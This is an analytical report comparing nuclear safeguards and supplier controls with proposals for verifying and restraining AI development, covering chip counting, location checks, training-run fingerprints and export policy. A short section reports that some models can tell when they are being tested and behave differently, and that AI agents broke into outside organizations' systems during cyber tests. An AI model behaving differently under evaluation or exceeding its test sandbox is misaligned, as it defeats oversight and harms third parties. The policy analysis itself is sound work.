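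For the most dangerous materials, the International Atomic Energy Agency's deadline for detecting diversion is longer than the time needed to make bomb parts. Cochran, who opposed the use of plutonium fuel, argued that even the time needed to make the parts is too short for the agency to report to its Board, the Board to go to the UN Security Council, and diplomats to act. He also considered the agency's "significant quantities" of plutonium and highly enriched uranium, the amounts it treats as enough for a bomb, about eight times too large. The deadlines are planning targets, and the agency may lengthen them in countries where it has found no sign of secret activity. They can still deter a government that doesn't know how soon inspectors will notice a loss, but they don't guarantee other countries enough time to stop it from making a bomb.

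### Ten bombs' worth of measurement error

Reactor fuel comes in assemblies that inspectors can count, so none should be missing. A reprocessing plant handles plutonium as liquids and powders, some of which sticks to pipes or leaves with the waste, so the measured amount never exactly matches the plant's records.

Japan designed its Rokkasho plant to process 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. The fuel is about 1% plutonium, so the plant would handle about 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year. One significant quantity is 8 kilograms, or 0.1% of that yearly flow. The IAEA expects a measurement error of about 1% at such a plant, which is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities.

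The loss that inspectors could reliably detect from a yearly balance is larger still. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, gives the formula that the IAEA used to apply:

detectable loss = 3.29 × measurement error × plutonium processed between inventories

If inspectors set the alarm at 1.645 times the standard error, a plant with no real loss will trip it only 5% of the time. For inspectors to catch a real loss 95% of the time, the loss must exceed the alarm level by another 1.645 standard errors, which brings the total to 3.29. Using a 1% error and a throughput of about 7,500 kilograms, Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology calculated in 1990 that the detectable loss at Rokkasho would be 246 kilograms, more than 30 significant quantities.

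One remedy is to balance the plutonium accounts more often, so that less plutonium passes through the plant between balances. By the same formula, a monthly balance would detect a loss of about 20 kilograms and a weekly one about 5. These figures are optimistic, because plutonium is harder to measure while the plant is running, and a patient government could take a little each week.

The IAEA therefore also monitors the route plutonium would have to take out of the plant. *Designing and Operating for Safeguards* (Johnson and Ehinger, 2010) describes the system at Rokkasho. Instruments track solutions as they move between tanks, cameras and seals cover the stores, and an on-site laboratory analyzes samples without the delay of shipping them to Austria. Before the plant sealed its radioactive cells, inspectors traced critical pipes, helped calibrate nearly 100 tanks, and recorded the layout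 with a laser scanner so that they could detect later changes. The 1% error remains, but anyone diverting plutonium would have to defeat several systems at once. The system worked less well than it might have because the IAEA settled its requirements late, when the operator's contracts already made design changes difficult.

Lyman, a longtime critic of reprocessing, doubts that such systems work as advertised. By 1994 a Japanese fuel factory at Tokai had about 69 kilograms of plutonium unaccounted for, apparently stuck in its equipment. The operator resisted cutting the equipment open until a pressure group publicized the discrepancy, and then spent more than two years and $100 million bringing the figure below 10 kilograms. At Britain's Thorp plant, a broken pipe leaked solution containing an estimated 190 kilograms of plutonium. The plant's accountants noticed an anomaly only after eight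 months, although its owner had described its accounting as near real time. Both cases show how long a large discrepancy can go unexplained even where the government cooperates, though neither shows that anyone diverted plutonium.

### Iraq's second program

In the 1980s, IAEA inspectors visited Iraq's nuclear research center at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year and found its declared material in order. Meanwhile, Iraq was trying to enrich uranium for a bomb, partly in buildings at Tuwaitha that the inspectors did not visit.

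After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go almost anywhere in the country. That June, as Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots, inspectors photographed trucks carrying away large pieces of calutrons, machines that use magnets to separate uranium isotopes. The United States had used calutrons for the Hiroshima bomb and later published much about them, but Western governments had been watching for more modern equipment.

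Iraq had also planned to misuse its declared material. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it began a crash program to extract highly enriched uranium from research reactor fuel that the IAEA was safeguarding. Inspectors came every six months, so Iraq might have finished the extraction between visits. The war interrupted the work, and the agency learned the full story only in 1995.

The secret enrichment program did more to change safeguards, because no improvement in measuring declared material would have found it. According to Bytchkov and Carlson (2024), the most significant changes to the system came after 1991. The agency first used powers it already had, for example to analyze dust from surfaces at declared sites. Even a well-run enrichment plant releases particles, and their isotopes can reveal uranium enriched beyond the declared level. But checking for undeclared sites required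 new legal powers, which countries could grant through the Additional Protocol, a model agreement the IAEA's Board approved in 1997.

A country with an Additional Protocol must tell the agency about its uranium mines, its fuel-cycle research and its manufacture of equipment such as centrifuges, even where no nuclear material is present. Inspectors can ask to see any building on a nuclear site, usually with 24 hours' notice and sometimes with two hours' notice. They can compare the country's declarations with satellite pictures, trade records and other governments' intelligence.

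The protocol is voluntary. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, 137 of the 182 countries with comprehensive safeguards had one in force. The agency concluded that all nuclear material had stayed in peaceful use in 75 of them. For 61 others, it could conclude this only about declared material.

Even with these powers, inspectors can't search a whole country. Marvin Miller, whom Cochran quotes, estimates that a centrifuge plant able to make one bomb's worth of uranium a year might need less than 100 kilowatts of power and 500 square meters of floor space. An Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret program in 2002, as Wasil and colleagues recount, and defectors revealed the Soviet Union's biological weapons.

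### What inspectors can see in Iran

Inspection also depends on a government continuing to let inspectors in. Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on June 12, 2025. Inspectors were to visit on June 13, but Israel began bombing that morning. The agency withdrew its staff at the end of the month for their safety, and Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation. The two sides agreed on inspection procedures in Cairo in September 2025, and Iran declared the agreement void that November, according to the Iranian news site Tabnak, which published a Persian text of the IAEA's report of November 13, 2026.

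According to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, inspectors could still visit only the Bushehr power reactor as of mid-November 2026, so the International Atomic Energy Agency said it was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of Iran's declared material. The agency's Board had referred Iran to the Security Council in September.

The last estimate of Iran's uranium enriched to 60%, 440.9 kilograms, dates from June 13, 2025. That amount contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The agency is meant to detect the loss of even one within a month, but 17 months had passed since that estimate. A year earlier, the agency had already reported that it "has lost continuity of knowledge" of the stocks at the bombed sites, according to CNA's *UN watchdog calls on Iran to urgently allow 'long overdue'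 uranium stockpile*.

The IAEA does not know exactly where the Isfahan plant is or whether it holds any nuclear material. *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile* (Weiss, 2026) relays a Reuters report that satellites have recorded vehicles near a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran stores uranium enriched to 60%. The images can't show what the vehicles carried. Libnanews (2026) points out in *Iran* that a failure to verify is not evidence of diversion. Iran says its aims are peaceful, and the attacks created obstacles to inspection. But if inspectors return, they will have to rebuild the inventory from damaged and perhaps buried material, and they may never complete it.

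### Counting chips

Most proposals for AI start with the chips. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Mauricio Baker studied how governments had checked one another's compliance with nuclear agreements. He concluded that, with enough preparation, checking large-scale AI development could be no harder than problems nuclear inspectors had already handled. That preparation included finding ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets, and setting up a partial system early so that governments could close its gaps when they had the political will. Sastry and colleagues argued more generally in 2024 for focusing on computing hardware because it can be detected and counted, its owners can deny it to others, and few companies make it.

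A large AI data center is much easier to find than a centrifuge plant. A centrifuge plant using 100 kilowatts could enrich enough uranium for a bomb in a year. The same power would run only about 70 of Nvidia's H100 chips, counting their servers and cooling. A data center with 100,000 of these chips draws well over 100 megawatts and needs a power connection that satellites and utility records can reveal.

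Counting the chips is harder. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes a global registry that would track each chip from factory to owner, with identity checks on buyers. The registry could work for new chips, but owners already have millions that no inspector has listed. Scher and colleagues would look for those chips with sales records, mandatory reports, power data, short-notice inspections, whistleblowers and national intelligence.

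Estimates of smuggling show how poorly AI chips are currently counted. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. That range spans more than a factor of ten, a far larger uncertainty than the 1% at Rokkasho. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's chips had reached China in three months despite tighter export controls.

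A missing chip matters more if its owner has many others. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and a well-run training job might use 40% of that. At that rate, 1,000 chips would take about a month to complete a run of 10^24 operations, the most that Scher and colleagues would allow. Sixteen chips, the most they would leave unmonitored, would take about five years. A single buyer with 140,000 smuggled H100s could complete a run a hundred times larger in three weeks. The smuggled chips are probably spread among many buyers and vary in quality, so an inspector would care most about finding large groups of them.

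Chips could also help verify their location. A trusted server sends a chip a coded message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometers of the server. A chip smuggled to Beijing can delay its reply to seem farther away, but it can't reply to a server in Singapore quickly enough to seem to be in Singapore. The method fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key and uses it to reply from another machine.

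In May 2025, members of the US Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which called for location checks on exported chips. That December, Reuters reported that Nvidia had built software that could show which country a chip was in, but customers could choose whether to install it. An optional check can help honest data center operators prove where their chips are, but it won't find chips whose owners have a reason to hide them.

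### Checking what the chips are doing

Regulators could know where the chips are and still not know what they are being used for. They can tell what a cluster could train from its speed in operations per second, but they need the total number of operations in a run to tell what its owner did train. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* mentions possible thresholds for both measures, such as 10^20 operations per second for a cluster, which is about 100,000 H100s at full speed.

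According to Cochran's paper, nuclear inspectors in 2005 could not verify an enrichment plant's true capacity. An owner could understate the capacity, bring in undeclared uranium after one monthly inspection, and enrich it before the next. The owner of a data center could likewise run a forbidden job between visits. Scher and colleagues would therefore give inspectors continuous physical access to the chips until reliable monitoring devices exist.

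In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a less intrusive way to do this. Each chip would occasionally save a coded fingerprint of the weights in its memory. The developer would keep records of its training runs, and inspectors could repeat small parts of a run to check that it produced the fingerprinted weights. Inspectors would need to examine only a sample of the chips. If a developer secretly used 10% of its chips for a forbidden run, checking 44 chosen at random would give a 99% chance of finding at least one. But the chips would have to keep accurate records, and nobody has yet shown that they could resist tampering by a government that physically holds them.

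A developer might also split a training run among several sites or pass it off as ordinary service to customers. Scher and colleagues would start by distinguishing training from running existing models. That has become harder because much recent training involves having a model attempt problems many times, then adjusting it based on the results. For most of this training, the chips do the same work as when they serve customers.

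Developers and governments will also resist letting outsiders see valuable models. Wasil and colleagues note that the United States rejected a way of verifying the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared exposing companies' secrets. Six countries partly solved this problem for centrifuge plants in the early 1980s, with procedures that let nuclear inspectors enter the centrifuge halls at unpredictable times but learn as little as possible about the machines. Shavit's fingerprints similarly let an inspector check a model's weights without taking a copy.

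### A theft that leaves nothing missing

Inspectors could confirm that a developer still has a particular set of weights by computing a short code from the file. The code changes if anyone alters a single number in the weights. But this check is nearly useless against theft, because a thief who copies the file leaves the original in place, and inspectors would find nothing missing however many copies exist elsewhere.

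Detection therefore has to happen as the weights leave the developer's systems. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Sending it takes about 22 hours at 100 megabits a second and three months at one megabit a second. In May 2025 Anthropic announced limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. These limits work a little like conversion time, because they give defenders longer to notice a theft. They don't stop an employee who walks out with a drive, or a rival that uses distillation.

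Police can remove the danger from stolen plutonium by recovering it, but if they recover a stolen copy of a model, they still can't know whether the thief made another.

### When the test causes the harm

Testing a model directly would avoid the need to infer its abilities from chips. But a model that fails to write a cyberattack in a test might succeed with better instructions or more time. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* objects that tests cover only dangers someone has already thought of. It proposes using them instead to update the limits on computing, lowering a limit when a model achieves the same results with fewer operations. The *International AI Safety Report* adds that some models can tell when they are being tested and may behave differently. Nuclear inspectors don't have this problem with uranium, because a sample gives the same reading whether or not they are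 present.

The tests can also do harm. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents had broken into the systems of outside organizations during tests of their cyber skills. Nobody had diverted anything. The developers still held the weights and were running the tests partly to find out how dangerous the models were.

The IAEA's deadlines depend on the delay between diverting material and having a weapon. In these incidents there was no such delay, because the model could already do harm when the developer switched it on. An inspector who examined a model only before its release, or checked each month that the weights were secure, would have arrived too late. The nearest nuclear equivalent is a laboratory accident, which safety regulators handle rather than safeguards inspectors. Preventing another such incident would require someone to check that the test systems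 are properly isolated before a test begins, and to have the power to stop the test within minutes.

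## Do rival exporters undo restraint?

A supplier's conditions restrain a buyer only if the buyer can't get the same goods elsewhere on easier terms. Suppose, with invented figures, that two countries compete to sell a reprocessing plant that would earn the winner $10 billion, and that a sale without strict conditions creates a danger that costs each of them $3 billion. If both insist on conditions, each has an even chance of the sale, worth $5 billion on average. If only one drops its conditions, it wins the sale and gains $7 billion after the cost of the danger, while its rival loses $3 billion. If both drop them, each gains $2 billion on average. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each country does better by dropping its conditions whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither did.

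### Why governments sell

Real suppliers also care who the buyer is. *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (Fuhrmann 2009) used his data on more than 2,000 nuclear cooperation agreements and found that governments gave civilian nuclear help mainly to strengthen their allies, to draw closer to the enemies of their enemies and, if they were democracies, to support other democracies. It found very little evidence that concern about proliferation guided them. China's help to Pakistan fits this pattern, since both countries are rivals of India.

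A government that uses exports to court another country will be reluctant to impose conditions that country resents. But a seller with strategic motives is also open to strategic pressure, especially from its allies. The United States relied on this in the 1970s, when the sellers were France and West Germany.

### Three sales in the 1970s

By the mid-1970s, French and West German manufacturers that had started out building reactors under American licenses were bidding against American companies. Westinghouse was building Brazil's first power reactor, but the US government would not let American companies sell enrichment or reprocessing plants. In June 1975 West Germany agreed to supply Brazil with both, along with up to eight reactors. Brazil accepted IAEA safeguards on everything West Germany supplied, but it had not joined the NPT, and West Germany did not require it to open the rest of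 its nuclear program to inspectors. France also agreed to sell reprocessing plants to South Korea and Pakistan.

South Korea canceled its order for a small reprocessing plant in January 1976 rather than risk losing American support. The United States had threatened to withhold financing for South Korea's next power reactor, and American troops were helping to defend the country against North Korea.

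Pakistan refused to cancel its contract for a French reprocessing plant, even after Secretary of State Henry Kissinger offered it attack aircraft in August 1976 and the United States cut off aid the following year. American officials had more success with France, which announced in December 1976 that it would sell no more reprocessing plants, though it did not cancel the contract with Pakistan. France later proposed changing the design so that the plutonium would come out mixed with uranium. Pakistan rejected the change, which strengthened the suspicion that it wanted the plutonium for weapons, and France withdrew in 1978. By then Pakistan had many of the plant's drawings.

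West Germany would not break its contract with Brazil, despite pressure from President Carter, but in 1977 it too promised to sell no more reprocessing plants. The deal failed mostly because Brazil ran short of money and the enrichment method, which used jets of gas instead of centrifuges, consumed too much electricity to be economical. Nobody built the reprocessing plant, and only one of the eight reactors has ever run. Brazil's navy developed centrifuges in a separate program without inspectors, and in 1987 the government announced that it could enrich uranium.

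American pressure therefore stopped two of the three sales. South Korea gave up its purchase because it depended on the United States, and France gave up its sale to Pakistan because it came to share the American view of that country. Neither condition held for the sale to Brazil, which went ahead.

### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

The main suppliers began meeting in London in 1975, in response to India's test. The first seven were the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan. In 1978 the group published guidelines with a "trigger list" of materials and equipment that members would export only if the buyer accepted IAEA safeguards on them. Members promised only to exercise restraint in exporting enrichment and reprocessing plants. France took part although it had not joined the NPT, and the Soviet Union met with its Cold War opponents because neither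 superpower wanted more countries to have the bomb.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group eased the prisoner's dilemma, because a supplier that required safeguards no longer had to expect a rival to win the sale by waiving them. The group tightened its rules as failures came to light. In 1992, after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program, members agreed to require safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear material. They also began telling one another when they refused to sell certain dual-use equipment, so that the buyer could not simply go to another supplier. In 2011, they made the Additional Protocol, or a regional equivalent, a condition for selling enrichment and reprocessing technology (Arms Control Association, 2026).

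The group now has 48 members, but its guidelines are not binding, and members have made exceptions for friendly countries. In 2008 the United States persuaded the group to exempt India from the 1992 rule, though the Arms Control Association points out that no American company has sold India a reactor since. China has kept selling power reactors to Pakistan, which doesn't meet the rule either, arguing that a deal made before China joined in 2004 covers the sales.

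### The Saudi agreement

Russia has become the leading exporter of reactors, with projects in countries including Turkey, Egypt and Bangladesh. China has completed power reactors abroad only in Pakistan, but it is now bidding more widely. Saudi Arabia has asked Russian, Chinese, French and South Korean companies to bid for its first two power reactors.

The Trump administration wants to win customers back. An executive order calls for more 123 agreements, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026), and AP reports that the administration is aiming for 20 nuclear business deals.

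In July 2026 the United States signed a 123 agreement with Saudi Arabia. Talks had stalled for more than a decade over American demands that the kingdom give up enrichment and reprocessing and adopt the Additional Protocol. The administration dropped both demands. Secretary of State Marco Rubio, who as a senator had co-written a bill that would have required them, defended the agreement. He told reporters that the United States would make no deal that risked proliferation, according to AP's *US and Saudi Arabia sign new nuclear agreement* (2026).

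Saudi Arabia gets access to American reactors and fuel, and a possible route to enrichment. The two governments will first spend two years studying whether enrichment there makes sense. If they then agree in writing, a plant could enrich uranium to 5%, and to as much as 20% after a further study. By the method Holdren used for reactor fuel, enriching uranium to 20% takes about 90% of the work needed to reach weapons grade, compared with 71% for 5%.

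The United States has not promised to supply an enrichment plant. According to an administration memo cited in NPR's *Trump administration signs commercial nuclear deal with Saudi Arabia* (2026), the agreement does not oblige it to transfer the technology. One option is a "black box" plant that Americans would build and run, but Saudi Arabia could seize it if relations between the two countries broke down. Davenport (2026), in *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that if the study goes against enrichment, Saudi Arabia can pursue it after ten years, alone or with another supplier.

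In return, Saudi Arabia promises peaceful use and accepts extra IAEA inspections at "covered sites", the sites where it works with the United States. Inspectors can visit them at the same short notice as under the Additional Protocol. But the Arms Control Association finds that inspectors apparently have no right to visit undeclared sites, which the protocol was mainly created to give them. The extra inspections therefore apply to the sites where a government planning to cheat would be least likely to do so.

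The main argument for the deal is that a rival would otherwise make the sale. Cyprus Mail's *US says it reaches nuclear power deal with Saudi Arabia* (2026) reports that Saudi Arabia has long said it could turn to China or Russia, which have different standards. This threat is real for reactors, since both countries are bidding, but weaker for enrichment. Neither has supplied Saudi Arabia with enrichment technology, and under the 2011 guidelines, they should not do so without the Additional Protocol or an equivalent. Russia's state nuclear company also prefers to sell fuel for a reactor's whole life, and it would lose that business if a customer enriched its own uranium. In this case commercial interest supports restraint, and the United States is the supplier weakening the 2011 condition it pushed for.

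Other buyers will notice the terms Saudi Arabia gets. The United Arab Emirates can ask for new terms too, and Matthew Bunn of Harvard told NPR that Iran would be less willing to accept intrusive inspections if Saudi Arabia did not have to. Trump has also said that the deal depends on Saudi Arabia recognizing Israel. The text does not include this condition, but it fits Fuhrmann's account of why governments sell. AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), published on December 3, predicted that the agreement would come into force later that month, though a new Democratic Congress could make it hard to carry out.

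### A quota for chips, and its repeal

The United States began AI exports with a much stronger position than it has in reactors, since American companies design nearly all the best chips. In January 2025 the departing Biden administration published the "diffusion rule", which divided the world into three groups. Close allies could buy chips almost freely. China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes could buy none. Most countries fell in between, and the Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) sets out their terms:

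- A company could buy the equivalent of about 1,700 H100 chips a year without a license.
- A country could import about 50,000 in total from 2025 to 2027, or twice as many if its government signed an agreement with Washington.
- Data center operators could go beyond these limits if they met strict security standards and reported regularly. American operators also had to keep most of their advanced chips at home.
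- Developers could send the weights of models trained on the very largest clusters only to companies based in allied countries, and only under strict security.

The quotas were substantial. At 40% of full speed, 50,000 H100s in one place could complete a GPT-4-sized training run in about twelve days. The buyer made promises about security and reporting, which an inspector could check at a data center more easily than what the chips were computing. A buyer could exploit a loophole by setting up several shell companies and claiming the license-free allowance for each.

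The rule also annoyed friendly governments outside the favored group, including India and Israel. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would repeal the rule, so nobody learned whether it would have worked. The Carnegie Endowment had warned that without a general framework, the government would end up chasing smugglers from country to country. On November 16, 2026, the administration moved to tighten scrutiny of chip exports to several countries and to limit sales to foreign data centers that planned to rent computing to Chinese companies, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

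### Complete systems for trusted buyers

The administration put more effort into promotion. Its American AI Exports Program offers foreign buyers complete packages of chips, data systems, models, security and applications. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department named 33 groups of companies on the same day it moved to tighten chip exports. American diplomats will offer these groups' packages from a "menu". (SI stands for "Super Intelligence", the US government's new official name for AI.) The sellers get faster export reviews and help finding federal financing.

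Under the criteria described in Mondaq's *Commerce Calls For Proposals For American AI Exports Program*, at least 51% of the value of a package's hardware should normally be American, and officials weigh cybersecurity and the intended use. Proposals look stronger if they target a market where a Chinese supplier might otherwise win. These criteria are mostly about the seller and include no standard pledge from the buyer like the one in a 123 agreement, so any promise and any means of checking it will depend on the individual contract or export license. A package like Salesforce's, which runs on the company's own cloud, will be easier to withdraw than one that puts chips in the buyer's data center, because the buyer would keep the chips.

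*It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) argues that the government should use the program as economic statecraft and stop treating it as a way to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. When the government helps with a sale that would happen without it, it gives something away and gets no promise in return.

### Pax Silica

The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 with Japan, South Korea, Australia, Singapore and Israel, to secure the supply of minerals, chips and energy that AI needs. By June 2026 it also included the Netherlands, Germany, India, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and the European Union, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). Several members control chokepoints in the chip supply chain, so Pax Silica is the nearest thing AI has to a suppliers' group. Taiwan, the home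 of TSMC, is not on the newspaper's list of members.

Members can expect easier trade with one another, and one project will speed trusted shipments of AI goods through Panama. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners also signed a declaration pledging to work together against theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). They plan five working groups, including one on security, but have announced no inspection body.

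The two organizations have different purposes. The nuclear suppliers met to agree on what they would refuse to sell. Jacob Helberg, the American official who runs Pax Silica, wants governments to approach AI mainly as an opportunity. He calls Pax Silica "an action platform, not another international bureaucracy" in The Free Press Journal's *US Launches Pax Silica Initiative To Strengthen Cooperation*.

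### Chips that China could buy and didn't

American policy on chip exports to China has changed more than once. After banning the best chips in 2022, the United States agreed in December 2025 to let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200, which is two generations behind the company's leading chips. It still refuses to allow sales of the more advanced Blackwell chips. Under a January 2026 rule, Chinese buyers must follow compliance procedures, including screening, and laboratories in the United States test the chips before shipment, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Total shipments can't exceed half of what American customers buy.

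Those tests confirm what the chip can do, but they can't show who will use it after delivery, or for what. Cybernews' *An empty building in China just got approved to buy Nvidia chips* relays a New York Times investigation of one approved buyer, New Matrix. Reporters found its listed address empty, and corporate records linked its owners to a firm under American trade restrictions. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three unnamed people who said the head of export controls had pressed his staff to approve sales faster. If that is right, the United States was weakening its own checks before any competitor forced it to.

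China's government turned out to be stricter than America's. It licensed imports case by case and encouraged Chinese companies to use domestic chips. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported in August that ByteDance and Tencent had to keep most of their American-approved chips outside the mainland. By November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter, more than four times the central estimate of advanced chips smuggled into China in 2024. Nvidia, which had sold $2.4 billion worth of its licensed chips to China in a quarter, then stopped shipping them there and did not explain why.

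Chinese developers attach fewer conditions to the AI they export. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, anyone could download the weights under a license that required little more than keeping the copyright notice, and users didn't have to promise anything about how they would use the model. An American supplier that attaches conditions to hosted access therefore competes with models that are free, cannot be withdrawn once downloaded and are, on average, only a few months behind American ones.

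### Leverage or rivals

Supporters of chip exports expect them to create dependence, as in Belfield's plan, because customers that need each new generation of chips have a reason to stay on good terms with Washington. Nvidia's Jensen Huang argued that keeping American companies out of China could benefit Chinese chipmakers. Opponents reply that selling chips to a rival helps it train competing models, and that a buyer can use them while it builds its own industry.

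China's behavior weakens the first argument, at least for China. Its government foresaw the dependence and limited its purchases. But it was already building a domestic industry under the earlier ban, so refusing to sell hasn't prevented that either. The United States can still affect how much computing power Chinese developers have in the meantime, which favors restricting sales. The case for leverage is stronger in countries with no prospect of making advanced chips, provided Washington asks for commitments in return and is willing to stop supplying countries that break them.

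American nuclear exports to South Korea gave Washington leverage but also helped create a rival exporter. American reactors and fuel helped Washington stop South Korea from buying a reprocessing plant in 1976. Korean companies also learned from American designs, went on to build the Emirates' reactors, and are now competing for the Saudi contract. This rivalry emerged decades after Washington used its leverage, and South Korea is an ally that follows the suppliers' guidelines.

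### What a suppliers' agreement on AI would need

The Nuclear Suppliers Group included the Soviet Union from the start. An AI group without China could coordinate chip exports for some years, but it could not restrict Chinese models that are already free to download. After the November declaration, China said it opposed closed, exclusive groupings in AI.

Nuclear suppliers could also list the goods they controlled. An AI suppliers' group could list chips by performance and chipmaking machines by type, much as existing export controls do. For models, its members would need something like the capability thresholds used in if-then commitments, and they would have to treat publication as an export. Nuclear suppliers could hold back a shipment while they consulted one another, but a developer can publish a model worldwide in an afternoon. Even the diffusion rule exempted weights that a developer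 had already published.

The trigger list worked because the IAEA existed. A supplier could make inspection a condition of sale without sending its own inspectors, and a buyer could accept without opening its plants to a competitor. AI has no equivalent body to inspect data centers.

Finally, the nuclear suppliers had a common fear. India's test had shown both superpowers, which disagreed about much else in 1975, that civilian exports could create a nuclear state neither wanted. American and Chinese officials may be developing a similar fear of AI misuse. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two governments would discuss how to warn each other of safety problems and share methods of testing advanced systems. VOA reports that the emergency mechanism they had discussed in September was not yet working.

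## How much was nuclear power worth, and what does commercial value do to restraint?

Exporters weaken their conditions to win sales they consider valuable. Early on, governments and companies expected nuclear power to be worth far more than it turned out to be. Nuclear controls may have succeeded because, with less value at stake, governments and companies gave up less by accepting them. If so, AI will be harder to restrain, because it already earns a great deal and its developers expect much more.

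### What Strauss said

In a 1954 speech to science writers, Lewis Strauss predicted that their children would have "electrical energy too cheap to meter" in their homes, but he did not name the source of the electricity. He also expected the end of great famines, fast and safe travel by sea and air, and much longer lives.

Strauss almost certainly meant fission, the process used in reactors, though the nuclear industry later claimed that he meant fusion, which joins light atoms together. In 1980 its trade group, the Atomic Industrial Forum, argued that he could not mention fusion openly because the government's research on it was still secret. In *Too Cheap to Meter*, Thomas Wellock, the historian of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, finds no support for this claim in Strauss's papers. The staff's suggestions for the speech concerned the civilian reactor program. A few days after the speech,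 a radio interviewer asked Strauss about commercial power from "atomic piles", an old name for reactors, and he repeated the prediction and said the day might be "close at hand". When he revealed the fusion program in 1955, he called fusion power a very long-range prospect.

Power companies did not believe Strauss. The president of Cleveland Electric Illuminating called his prediction a myth, because fuel made up only a small part of a customer's bill. Even if fuel were free, customers would still have to pay for the plant, the wires and the staff. The trade magazine Electrical World called the prediction a "delusion". Strauss had told his audience that he was speaking for himself. James Ramey, a former AEC commissioner, later said that nobody took the prediction very seriously. That was true of engineers, but William Laurence of the New York Times, who heard the speech, wrote that within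 a decade nuclear fuel would probably be so cheap that only hydroelectric power could compete.

### Forecasts and outcomes

Official forecasts were cautious at first. In 1954 none of the AEC's reactor projects was expected to produce much civilian power within ten years, according to Holl and colleagues. By 1962 the AEC was telling President Kennedy that nuclear plants might produce up to two-thirds of American electricity by 2000, though it called this optimistic.

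Orders rose quickly after December 1963, when a New Jersey utility ordered a reactor at Oyster Creek from General Electric at a fixed price, adjustable only for inflation. The utility expected the plant to be cheaper than a conventional one within five years of opening. Other utilities bought eight more of these "turnkey" plants, and within four years of the Oyster Creek announcement, utilities had ordered 75 nuclear plants in all. By 1967 they were ordering reactors of 800 to 1,100 megawatts, although the largest in operation produced 255. Buyers could learn little from a fixed price about what a reactor cost to build, and as late as 1970, complete cost figures existed for only five large plants.

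The AEC raised its forecasts as the orders came in. According to the magazine Resources, the top of one range tended to become the bottom of the next. In May 1967 the AEC forecast that American nuclear capacity in 1980 would most likely be about 150 gigawatts (GW), or 150 large reactors.

Most of the forecasts in the table come from *Nuclear Power Growth and Fuel Requirements, 1975-2000*, a 1975 article by Goodman and Krymm published by the IAEA. The last forecast is the IAEA's own from 1980. The world total for soon after 2000 comes from *Nuclear Power Development* (Bodanski, 2004), and the other outcomes are rounded official figures.

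| Forecast | Year of forecast | Predicted, GW | Built, GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| US capacity in 1980 | 1962 | 40 | about 52 |
| US capacity in 1980 | 1967 | 145 | about 52 |
| US capacity in 1980 | 1971 | 151 | about 52 |
| US capacity in 1980 | 1974 | 102 | about 52 |
| US capacity in 2000 | 1974 | 850 to 1,400 | about 98 |
| World capacity in 1980 | 1975 | 255 | about 135 |
| World capacity in 2000 | 1975 | 3,600 | about 360 |
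| World capacity in 2000 | 1980 | 1,030 to 1,650 | about 360 |

The 1962 forecast for 1980 was too low. The 1971 forecast was almost three times too high, and even the 1974 forecast was twice the actual figure. The IAEA's 1975 forecast for the world in 2000 was wrong by a factor of ten. Goodman and Krymm knew that such forecasts were unreliable, and wrote that they depended on the forecaster's optimism and when they were made.

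### Why so few reactors

American reactors cost about three times what utilities had expected. *Nuclear Power's Role in Generating Electricity* (Congressional Budget Office, 2008) compared estimates with final costs for 75 reactors begun between 1966 and 1977. Adjusted for inflation and excluding interest, the average estimate was $938 per kilowatt and the average cost was $2,959. Manufacturers were building much larger reactors than any they had tested, and regulators changed their safety requirements during construction.

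Interest made the overruns worse. As an invented example, suppose a utility spends $1 billion on a plant in equal yearly payments. If it finishes in five years and borrows at 5%, the plant costs about $1.1 billion by the time it opens. If it takes twelve years and borrows at 12%, the total is about $2 billion. American utilities moved from something like the first situation toward the second during the 1970s.

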